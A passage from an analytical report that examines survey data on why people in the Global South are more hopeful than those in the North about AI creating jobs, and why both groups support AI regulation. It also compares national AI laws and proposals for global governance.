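| Optimistic in general | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
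| Optimists who are hopeful about AI and jobs | 48 (60%) | 9 (30%) | 57 (52%) |
| Pessimists who are hopeful about AI and jobs | 12 (60%) | 21 (30%) | 33 (37%) |

People in country A are more optimistic in general and more hopeful about AI. But within each country, optimists and pessimists gave the same answers about AI, so general optimism can't have made individuals more hopeful about it. Something else about country A, such as a growing software industry, must have affected both groups. If the 200 respondents were pooled, optimists would still be 15 points more hopeful, because most of them live in country A.

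The Compass shows that a link found among individuals can reverse when regions are compared. In 2025, 89 percent of people who could save regularly said their own life was going in the right direction, compared with 58 percent of those living beyond their means. Savers were also more positive about their country and the world. Yet the North was much less optimistic than the South, even though more of its people could save (61 percent, compared with 49 percent in the South).

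Without individual answers, it is still possible to work out how strong a link between people would have to be. Suppose that in both groups, people with a positive outlook agree with the jobs statement *d* points more often than everyone else. If *s* and *n* are the shares of Southerners and Northerners with that outlook, it produces a gap of

(*s* − *n*) × *d*.

To explain the whole 23-point gap of 2025, *d* has to be 23 ÷ (*s* − *n*). The last column of this table shows how much of the gap a link of 40 points would explain. A link of that size is about twice the difference between the youngest and oldest respondents on the jobs question.

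| Possible explanation (2025) | South (%) | North (%) | *d* needed to explain the whole gap | Points explained if *d* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools are important in daily life | 73 | 38 | 66 | 14 |
| The world is going in the right direction | 50 | 19 | 74 | 12 |
| Optimistic that political leaders can handle world problems | 48 | 21 | impossible | 11 |
| Optimistic about technology improving living conditions | 65 | 39 | 88 | 10 |
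| AI has had a positive impact on everyday life | 71 | 47 | impossible | 10 |
| The country is going in the right direction | 58 | 35 | 100 | 9 |

"Impossible" means that the formula would require more than 100 percent or less than 0 percent of some group to agree. Views of the country could explain the whole gap only if everybody who thought their country was going in the right direction was hopeful about AI and jobs, and nobody else was. Attitudes rarely match that closely. The FII Institute found a difference of only 67 points (92 against 25 percent) between the happiest and unhappiest people on whether their own lives were going well, which is nearly the same question as how happy they are.

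None of these explanations is therefore likely to be enough by itself. With a strong but believable link of 40 points, each accounts for roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the gap. Their contributions can't simply be added up, because someone who likes AI tools is probably also optimistic about technology. But a single survey question measures outlook crudely, and several questions together might explain more than any one row suggests.

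### Economic growth and a sense of opportunity

People who have seen incomes rise for most of their lives may expect a new technology to continue the trend, while to people in an economy that hardly grows, it can look like a competitor for a fixed number of jobs. At the World Bank's estimates of potential growth without AI, a developing economy would double in size in about 17 years and an advanced one in about 58. The difference in growth per person is smaller because populations grow faster in poorer countries.

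China and Vietnam fit this explanation well, since both have grown quickly for decades and, in 2025, about nine in ten respondents in each thought their country was on the right track. Nigeria doesn't fit, because its average income was lower in 2024 than ten years earlier, yet 90 percent of its respondents were optimistic about their own future, the highest share in the survey. Spain was one of Europe's fastest-growing large economies in 2024 and 2025, but only 13 percent of Spaniards thought the world was going in the right direction.

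Whether people think they can get ahead may matter more than recent growth. A person who expects hard work to be rewarded may see AI as something to learn and profit from. In 2025, 69 percent of people in the Global South and 55 percent in the Global North believed that someone who works very hard can move up in society. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the highest figure in 2026 was 89 percent, in both Saudi Arabia and Egypt, which are in the region that was most hopeful about AI and jobs. Saudis were also the most likely to think that people like them could start a business.

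These are still comparisons between countries. A proper test would be to check whether people in Egypt whose incomes have risen are more hopeful about AI than those whose incomes have not.

### Age

Young people have more years to benefit from AI and have invested less in skills it may replace. In 2025, they were more hopeful than older people on every question about the future. For example, 63 percent of under-35s were optimistic about technology improving living conditions, compared with 39 percent of over-65s.

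The 19-point age gap on the jobs question is measured across all 32 countries pooled together, so it has the same weakness as the last column of the invented example. Some of the gap must be an effect of region, because Southern populations are younger.

Region can't explain all of the 19-point gap between the under-35s and the over-65s. If age made no difference within the South or the North, 87 percent of the under-35s would have to be Southerners for their agreement to reach 55 percent, and only 4 percent of the over-65s for theirs to be 36 percent. If the shares were a more realistic 70 and 20 percent, region would account for about 12 of the 19 points (0.5 × the 23-point gap between South and North), leaving 7 or 8 for age itself.

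Age would then explain very little of the gap between North and South. With an age effect of 7.5 points instead of 19, the younger Southern samples would raise Southern hope by about two points rather than five. But age may also affect a whole society. A country with many young people has more new businesses and first-time workers, and its older residents may become more hopeful too.

### Trust in governments and companies

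Whether AI brings good jobs depends partly on what governments and employers do. Governments can pay for retraining, and employers can use AI to help their staff or to replace them. People who expect both to behave decently have more reason to be hopeful.

Trust in government fits the regional pattern. In 2025, 48 percent of people in the Global South were optimistic that political leaders could deal with geopolitical challenges, compared with 21 percent in the Global North. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that in Saudi Arabia in 2026, 73 percent were satisfied with the government's economic policies and 67 percent with its efforts against inequality. The figure for inequality was the highest of the 32 countries. But fear of criticising the government may have raised these figures.

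In 2025, 73 percent of people in each group thought technology companies had too much power compared with governments, and nearly equal shares expected the companies to put profit before safety. Because this distrust is about equally common in both groups, it can't explain the gap unless it affects the groups differently. For example, a Kenyan who distrusts an American AI company may still expect it to hire people in Nairobi, while an American who distrusts it may expect to be laid off.

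### Using AI

In its 2025 report, the FII Institute favours the explanation that young people and Southerners have had better experiences with AI, which probably makes it easier for them to picture how AI could create good jobs. For example, a tailor who has used a chatbot to find new customers can easily imagine AI creating work, whereas someone who has only read about AI has to rely on other people's accounts.

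The Compass's largest gap in this area concerns use. In 2025, 73 percent of respondents in the South and 38 percent in the North called generative AI tools important in their daily lives. The figure was 92 percent in Ghana and Nigeria, 32 percent in Sweden and 23 percent in France. The South also led by more than 30 points on online courses and remote-work tools, which suggests that these respondents are enthusiastic about digital services in general. Some of that enthusiasm surely comes from interviewing mainly well-connected city people in poorer countries.

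Ipsos found in 2026 that 62 percent of workers across 32 countries said AI had saved them time at work in the past year. The share was 70 percent among workers with higher incomes and 54 percent among those with low incomes. It was 68 percent in Generation Z and 46 percent among baby boomers. Better-off workers thus reported better experiences with AI, although people in poorer countries are more hopeful about it, so comparing individuals would again lead to the opposite conclusion about income from comparing countries.

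Hope may also lead to good experiences. Someone who expects AI to help is more likely to try it, keep using it and notice when it works. Expectations can also exceed experience. In the Ipsos survey, 54 percent of people said AI products had already changed their lives, but 66 percent expected a greater impact in the next three to five years. So at least 12 percent of respondents expected more from AI even though it hadn't yet changed their lives.

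An experiment could test whether using AI makes people more hopeful about jobs. Researchers could give a random half of a group free access to an AI assistant and some training, then ask everyone the jobs question six months later. If the half with access were more hopeful than the other half, use would be a cause.

### News coverage

People know their own lives directly but learn about the national economy mostly from the news. If Northern media report mainly on layoffs and lawsuits, while Southern media report on new data centres and government plans, the two publics could reach opposite conclusions about AI even if their own experiences were the same.

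The answers fit the pattern this mechanism would produce. In 2025, the share of Northerners who thought things were going in the right direction was 54 points lower for the world than for their own lives. Among Southerners, the difference was 28 points. Northerners' doubts about AI were likewise more about jobs in general than about their own jobs.

People in China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, where the state has great influence over the media, were also the least likely to think that deepfakes could topple governments. Between 54 and 55 percent thought so, compared with 77 percent in the United Kingdom and 75 percent in the United States. Media coverage there may worry people less. It is also possible that those governments are harder to topple, or that respondents would rather not discuss the subject.

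News coverage is the explanation with the least evidence. To measure its effect, researchers would have to record what coverage of AI people in each country see, then compare heavy and light news readers of the same age and education within each country.

### Separating outlook from job prospects

Comparing people who are alike in other ways would show which explanation matters more. One pair might be two 30-year-old accountants, one in Nairobi and one in Warsaw, who both use a chatbot every day and think the world is going in the right direction. If thousands of such pairs gave nearly the same answers about AI and jobs, the overall gap would come from differences between the two publics in traits such as age, occupation, AI use and outlook. If the Kenyans were still 20 points more hopeful, something about the countries themselves would have to explain it.

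The order of the comparisons also matters. Ipsos could first match people by age and occupation, which would remove much of the difference in exposure to AI, and then match them by use of AI and general optimism as well. Job prospects would be the better explanation if the gap shrank mainly at the first step, and outlook if it shrank mainly at the second. But a Kenyan may be optimistic because good jobs are becoming more common in Kenya, in which case matching by optimism would hide an effect of job prospects.

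Of the published results, the comparison with green jobs comes closest to such a test, but it compares averages rather than similar individuals.

Answers on jobs from Türkiye and Saudi Arabia would help test this view, if the institute published them. Türkiye is a middle-income country where only 24 percent of respondents were optimistic about their own future in 2025, while Saudi Arabia is rich and optimistic. If outlook matters most, Türkiye should be among the countries doubtful about AI's effect on jobs and Saudi Arabia among the hopeful ones. The reverse should hold if a country's income and mix of jobs matter most.

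A small change to the questionnaire would test this view better. Ipsos could ask half of the respondents about jobs in their own country and the other half about jobs in a named foreign country. If Kenyans were generally optimistic, they would also expect AI to create good jobs in Germany. If they were hopeful about Kenya but doubtful about Germany, they would be judging the two economies.

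## Why both groups want AI regulated

In the 2025 Compass answers, 86 percent of respondents in the Global South and 87 percent in the Global North wanted global rules for AI, although the two groups were 23 points apart on jobs. These answers don't suggest that people who expect good jobs from AI want governments to leave it alone.

The North and South percentages on regulation for 2026 are unconfirmed. The National reported that calls for regulation were growing, though support was already 87 percent worldwide in 2025, which left little room for an increase. In Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, 83 percent supported global rules for AI in 2026 and 79 percent opposed letting AI make final decisions in sensitive areas. Both figures are close to the 2025 averages for the South, but results from one country aren't enough to tell whether support rose across all 32 countries.

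The FII Institute's 2025 report gives the wording and the results for both groups, as percentages agreeing:

| Statement (2025) | All | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There should be a global framework/rules to regulate artificial intelligence" | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| "AI tools should not be used to make final decisions in sensitive areas", such as hiring, justice or healthcare | 81 | 82 | 80 |
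| "My country should develop its own AI technologies" and not rely on global technology companies | 77 | 73 | 79 |

Most Southern respondents who were hopeful about jobs must also have wanted rules. Of all Southern respondents, 58 percent were hopeful and only 14 percent opposed a global framework. Even if every opponent was hopeful, that leaves 44 percent who were hopeful and wanted rules, or about three-quarters of the hopeful group. By the same arithmetic, at least 80 percent of the North's doubters wanted rules.

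People's views on jobs seem to have had little effect on whether they wanted rules. Suppose that doubters support a global framework at the same rate *a* in both groups, and hopeful people at the same rate *b*. The 2025 figures then require

0.65*a* + 0.35*b* = 0.87 in the North, and

0.42*a* + 0.58*b* = 0.86 in the South.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.23(*a* − *b*) = 0.01, so doubters would be only about 4 points more likely to support regulation than hopeful people. Rounding in the published figures could raise that gap to 9 points. Either doubters and hopeful people want regulation for different reasons, or the statement is so easy to agree with that nearly everybody does.

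### Rules that make AI worth using

People who are hopeful about AI may want it regulated because they want to use it but can't check for themselves that it works. A patient in Nairobi, for example, can't test a diagnostic program. If a regulator has tested it, she can use it with some confidence, and the company that made it gains a customer.

In 2025, most respondents in the Global South said AI had improved their everyday lives, but only 47 percent would trust it to diagnose an illness, and 60 percent would trust it for savings advice. Many people who like AI evidently don't yet trust it with important things, and rules could help them trust it more.

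Rules might also spread AI's benefits more widely. Most Southern respondents feared that AI in schools would favour students with better technology, and 85 percent thought social and environmental effects should influence how companies invest, compared with 77 percent in the North. The institute quotes a 45-year-old Chinese man who looks forward to AI in shopping and elder care but wants safeguards against overusing it to replace workers.

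*AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, makes the same case to governments. It argues for regulation that builds in safeguards while promoting innovation.

Respondents in the Global North were much less likely than those in the Global South to use AI or find it helpful, but they wanted it regulated just as much, so a wish for trustworthy AI can't fully explain the support for regulation.

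### Rules as protection

People who expect AI to eliminate jobs or endanger society have a more obvious reason to want rules. Ipsos (2026) found that nearly everyone in the United States wants the government to play some part in AI, with strong agreement in both parties that the government should work to protect jobs.

In 2025, people in the two groups were about equally likely to fear AI and to want it regulated, but those in the South were more hopeful about jobs. If people want regulation mainly because they fear AI, that would explain why the South wants it despite being more hopeful.

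But fear doesn't explain much of the support for regulation. In the survey, 87 percent of respondents wanted global rules and 54 percent saw AI tools as a threat, so at least 33 percent wanted the rules without seeing the threat. Some of them may have wanted fairness or reliable products, and others may simply have thought that rules sound sensible.

### What happens when rules have a cost

Respondents can agree that there should be rules for AI without committing to any particular policy, because the statement doesn't specify a regulator, a penalty or a cost. A Swede who wants to ban facial recognition, a Nigerian who wants a law against fake videos and an executive who wants one light set of rules instead of fifty strict ones can all agree with it. People's tendency to agree with survey statements would raise the figure further.

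Other Compass statements from 2025 suggest how much mentioning a cost can reduce agreement. A statement on long-term challenges that mentioned more public debt got 68 percent agreement, one on national self-sufficiency that mentioned higher prices got 65 percent, and one on infrastructure that mentioned uncertain returns for investors got 61 percent. All three are well below the 87 percent for AI rules. The two groups also differed by 14 points on debt and 19 on infrastructure, compared with one point on AI rules. The statements cover different subjects, so this isn't a clean test, but an AI statement that mentioned a cost might well produce a similar split.

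Agreeing with a statement in the survey may not show what a respondent prioritizes. About two-thirds of respondents were willing to pay a little more for clean energy, and about two-thirds said affordable energy mattered more than environmental effects, so at least about a third must have agreed with both.

Two polls in rich countries did present AI rules as a tradeoff. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9 percent chose faster development. FGS Global's *Radar Pulse* reports that 63 percent of the public put AI safety ahead of the global AI race, with similar support in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan.

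Most people in the North, and especially in the United States, still support regulation when the alternative is faster AI development, so their support is more than politeness. But slower development is a vague drawback, and someone who doubts that AI will bring good jobs may not mind it at all. Choosing regulation would be harder if it meant paying 10 percent more for a phone or a bank account. FGS Global is also a communications consultancy that did the research to help companies influence the debate. It found opinion easy to change, with 37 percent of respondents taking a more positive view of AI after reading about its practical benefits.

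Neither poll covered a Southern country. The test would be more interesting there, because slower development would mean giving up something that most Compass respondents want. If support in Kenya or India stayed at 80 percent when the question mentioned slower access to AI, that would be strong evidence that people who are hopeful about AI want regulation for its own sake. If support fell to 50 percent, the apparent agreement between North and South would be largely due to the question's wording.

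A government that accepts international rules also gives up some freedom to act alone. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) found that 55 percent of people across the countries surveyed thought their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on national interests, though the question was not about AI. Support was among the highest in India (81 percent), South Korea (73) and Kenya (72) and among the lowest in Japan (34), Argentina (41) and Indonesia (45), so it did not divide neatly between North and South. The foundation's 2026 survey, *Seeking Security and Opportunity in a Stormy World*, again found strong support for countries working together. But the 2025 figure is 32 points lower than the Compass's 87 percent for global AI rules, so some supporters of AI rules would probably change their minds if the rules hurt their own country.

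### Whom people trust to regulate

People in the Global South often trust their governments to regulate AI more than people in the Global North do. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia, but only 44 percent in the United States, where 47 percent did not trust their country to do so. Trust was also high in some rich countries, such as Israel, at 72 percent. Many people in the poorer countries had heard little or nothing about AI, so their answers may mostly reflect trust in their current government.

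Ipsos likewise calls the United States an outlier, where trust in government regulation is low and nervousness about AI is high. It adds that the Trump administration's stated policy had been not to regulate AI at all, although that may be changing. More generally, the Ipsos World Affairs & Security Report (2026) found that people are increasingly worried about global risks, including AI, and unsure whether governments are prepared.

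People can want AI regulated even if they don't trust their government to do it well. An American who thinks Congress will regulate AI badly may still prefer that to leaving the decisions to technology companies. In the 2025 Compass, 81 percent of Northern respondents expected those companies to put profit before safety. Distrust of national leaders can also be a reason to want global rules. Across all 32 countries, 65 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with how transparent and accountable their political leaders were.

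When pollsters list possible regulators, people tend to support all of them. In a University of Melbourne survey, 76 percent of respondents in 47 countries expected international laws on AI, 71 percent wanted industry and government to regulate it together, and 69 percent expected national regulation. Those answers are compatible, but they don't help a government determine who should decide when an international body and a national ministry disagree.

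In 2025, at least 65 percent of Southern respondents wanted both global AI rules and AI made in their own country (86 + 79 − 100), as did at least 60 percent of Northern respondents. These goals can be compatible, just as countries can build their own cars to shared safety standards. But they would conflict if the global rules limited who may train the most powerful models, because the countries that already have such models would keep their lead.

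Few countries can afford to build everything themselves. The World Bank advises developing countries to adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and data rather than attempt huge all-purpose models, and to avoid depending on one supplier. They have more suppliers to choose from than before. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes China, India and the Gulf states as expanding what they offer. Saudi Arabia, where the FII Institute is based, is one of those Gulf states, so the institute has some self-interest in promoting "technological sovereignty".

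On regulation, the survey results conflict with some of what the institute publishes. Its website carries essays called *Innovation Not Regulation*, about how Europe can catch up in AI, and *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere*, which calls for rethinking the European Union's AI law. The institute nevertheless publicised the finding that 87 percent of people want global rules, so it probably did not want the poll to support those essays.

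### Which rules would affect jobs

Most kinds of AI regulation have little to do with employment. Product safety rules require a company to show that a medical chatbot gives sound advice, and data protection law limits what information an employer may collect about staff, but neither stops an employer from replacing staff with AI. Limits on the most advanced models are mainly meant to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control. These limits could delay job losses by delaying the systems that cause them, but they would also delay new jobs and better medicine.

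Worker protection and retraining affect jobs directly. A government can require notice and severance pay, make employers consult staff before introducing AI, or pay for courses. The Compass's statements on AI rules don't cover any of these measures. The closest one says that AI should not make final decisions in areas like hiring. Such a rule affects who gets a job and perhaps keeps a few recruiters in work, but it doesn't otherwise change the number of jobs.

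Existing laws have much the same emphasis. This table compares three places in the Compass's North with three in its South:

| Place | Main AI rules | What they do about work |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in force since 2024, with duties starting in stages | Bans most emotion recognition at work; strict duties for software that helps hire, promote or dismiss people |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Human oversight of "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring |
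| United States | No comprehensive federal law; a California law on the largest models took effect in January 2026 | The California law protects whistleblowers at AI developers |
| Vietnam | AI law in force since March 2026, with duties that depend on risk | Supports training for AI specialists |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and labelling | Platforms that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest |
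| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Calls for guidelines to limit harm to workers, including displacement |

None of these laws prevents an employer from replacing staff with AI, and only the Brazilian bill treats displacement as a problem in its own right. South Korea and Vietnam now have general AI laws, as does Kazakhstan, another of the survey's Southern countries, so governments in the hopeful South are not waiting for the North to legislate. These laws mean that the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* is out of date in calling the European Act the world's only comprehensive binding AI law.

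The European Union's strict rules for hiring software were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

The public wants to keep final decisions away from AI, which is more than most of these laws require. The European Act requires that a person be able to oversee a hiring system, but it doesn't require a person to make each decision. Data protection law comes closer, because in both the European Union and Kenya it gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made by a computer alone. In law, at least, a rejected job applicant in Nairobi has some of the protection that four in five Compass respondents wanted.

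Older labour law may matter more than any law written for AI. Employers in the European Union must consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, whether or not AI is the cause. In countries where most people work informally, such laws cover only a minority of workers. Affordable training or cheap access to AI would help a Kenyan street trader more than a rule about dismissals. This is one reason people in Nairobi and Berlin may want different policies when they call for "regulation".

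### Whose rules they would be

No government could meet the demand for a global framework alone, and little is in place so far. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but it isn't binding. The first binding international treaty on AI came from a regional body, the Council of Europe, in 2024.

Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, regard the UN as a leading force in AI governance and consider the choice of its next Secretary-General critical. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes one agreement with annexes that governments could negotiate separately. It would set up shared tests for the most advanced models, link the rules to fair access for poorer regions, and make national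 laws easier to combine without overriding them. The agreement would be hard to negotiate because it would answer several of the public's wishes at once. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that Bella Wilkinson argued at a summit panel in February 2026 that universal agreement is out of reach in the present political climate. Wilkinson suggested coalitions on particular issues instead, in which countries with few resources might share computing power.

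Poorer countries have good reason to worry about who writes the rules for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* argues that the debate has centred on the North, although countries that import AI want different things from countries that make it. American treaty negotiators, for example, might care most about how tests for dangerous models affect their companies, while Ghanaian negotiators might care more about whether a model understands Twi, what it costs, and who is liable when it gives a farmer bad advice. If the treaty covers only the American concerns, Ghana will get rules it doesn't need, and its own problems will go unaddressed.

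The usual reply is that poorer countries should not hurry to regulate, because the greater danger is that they adopt AI too slowly. Compliance costs are higher per customer in small markets. If a safety review costs $200,000, a company with 2 million customers in a country pays 10 cents per customer, while one with 20,000 pays $10 and may decide not to sell there. The World Bank expects poorer countries to gain less from AI mainly because of slow adoption, so rules that keep useful products out could do real harm.

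This is a good argument against copying the European Act in a small, poor country, but a weaker one against having any rules. A small country can accept another regulator's safety review, or share one with its neighbours, and concentrate on local problems such as language and liability. It also needs some rules if it wants people to use AI. More than half of the Compass's Southern respondents would not trust AI to diagnose them, and a clinic gains little from a cheap diagnostic program that its patients refuse to use.
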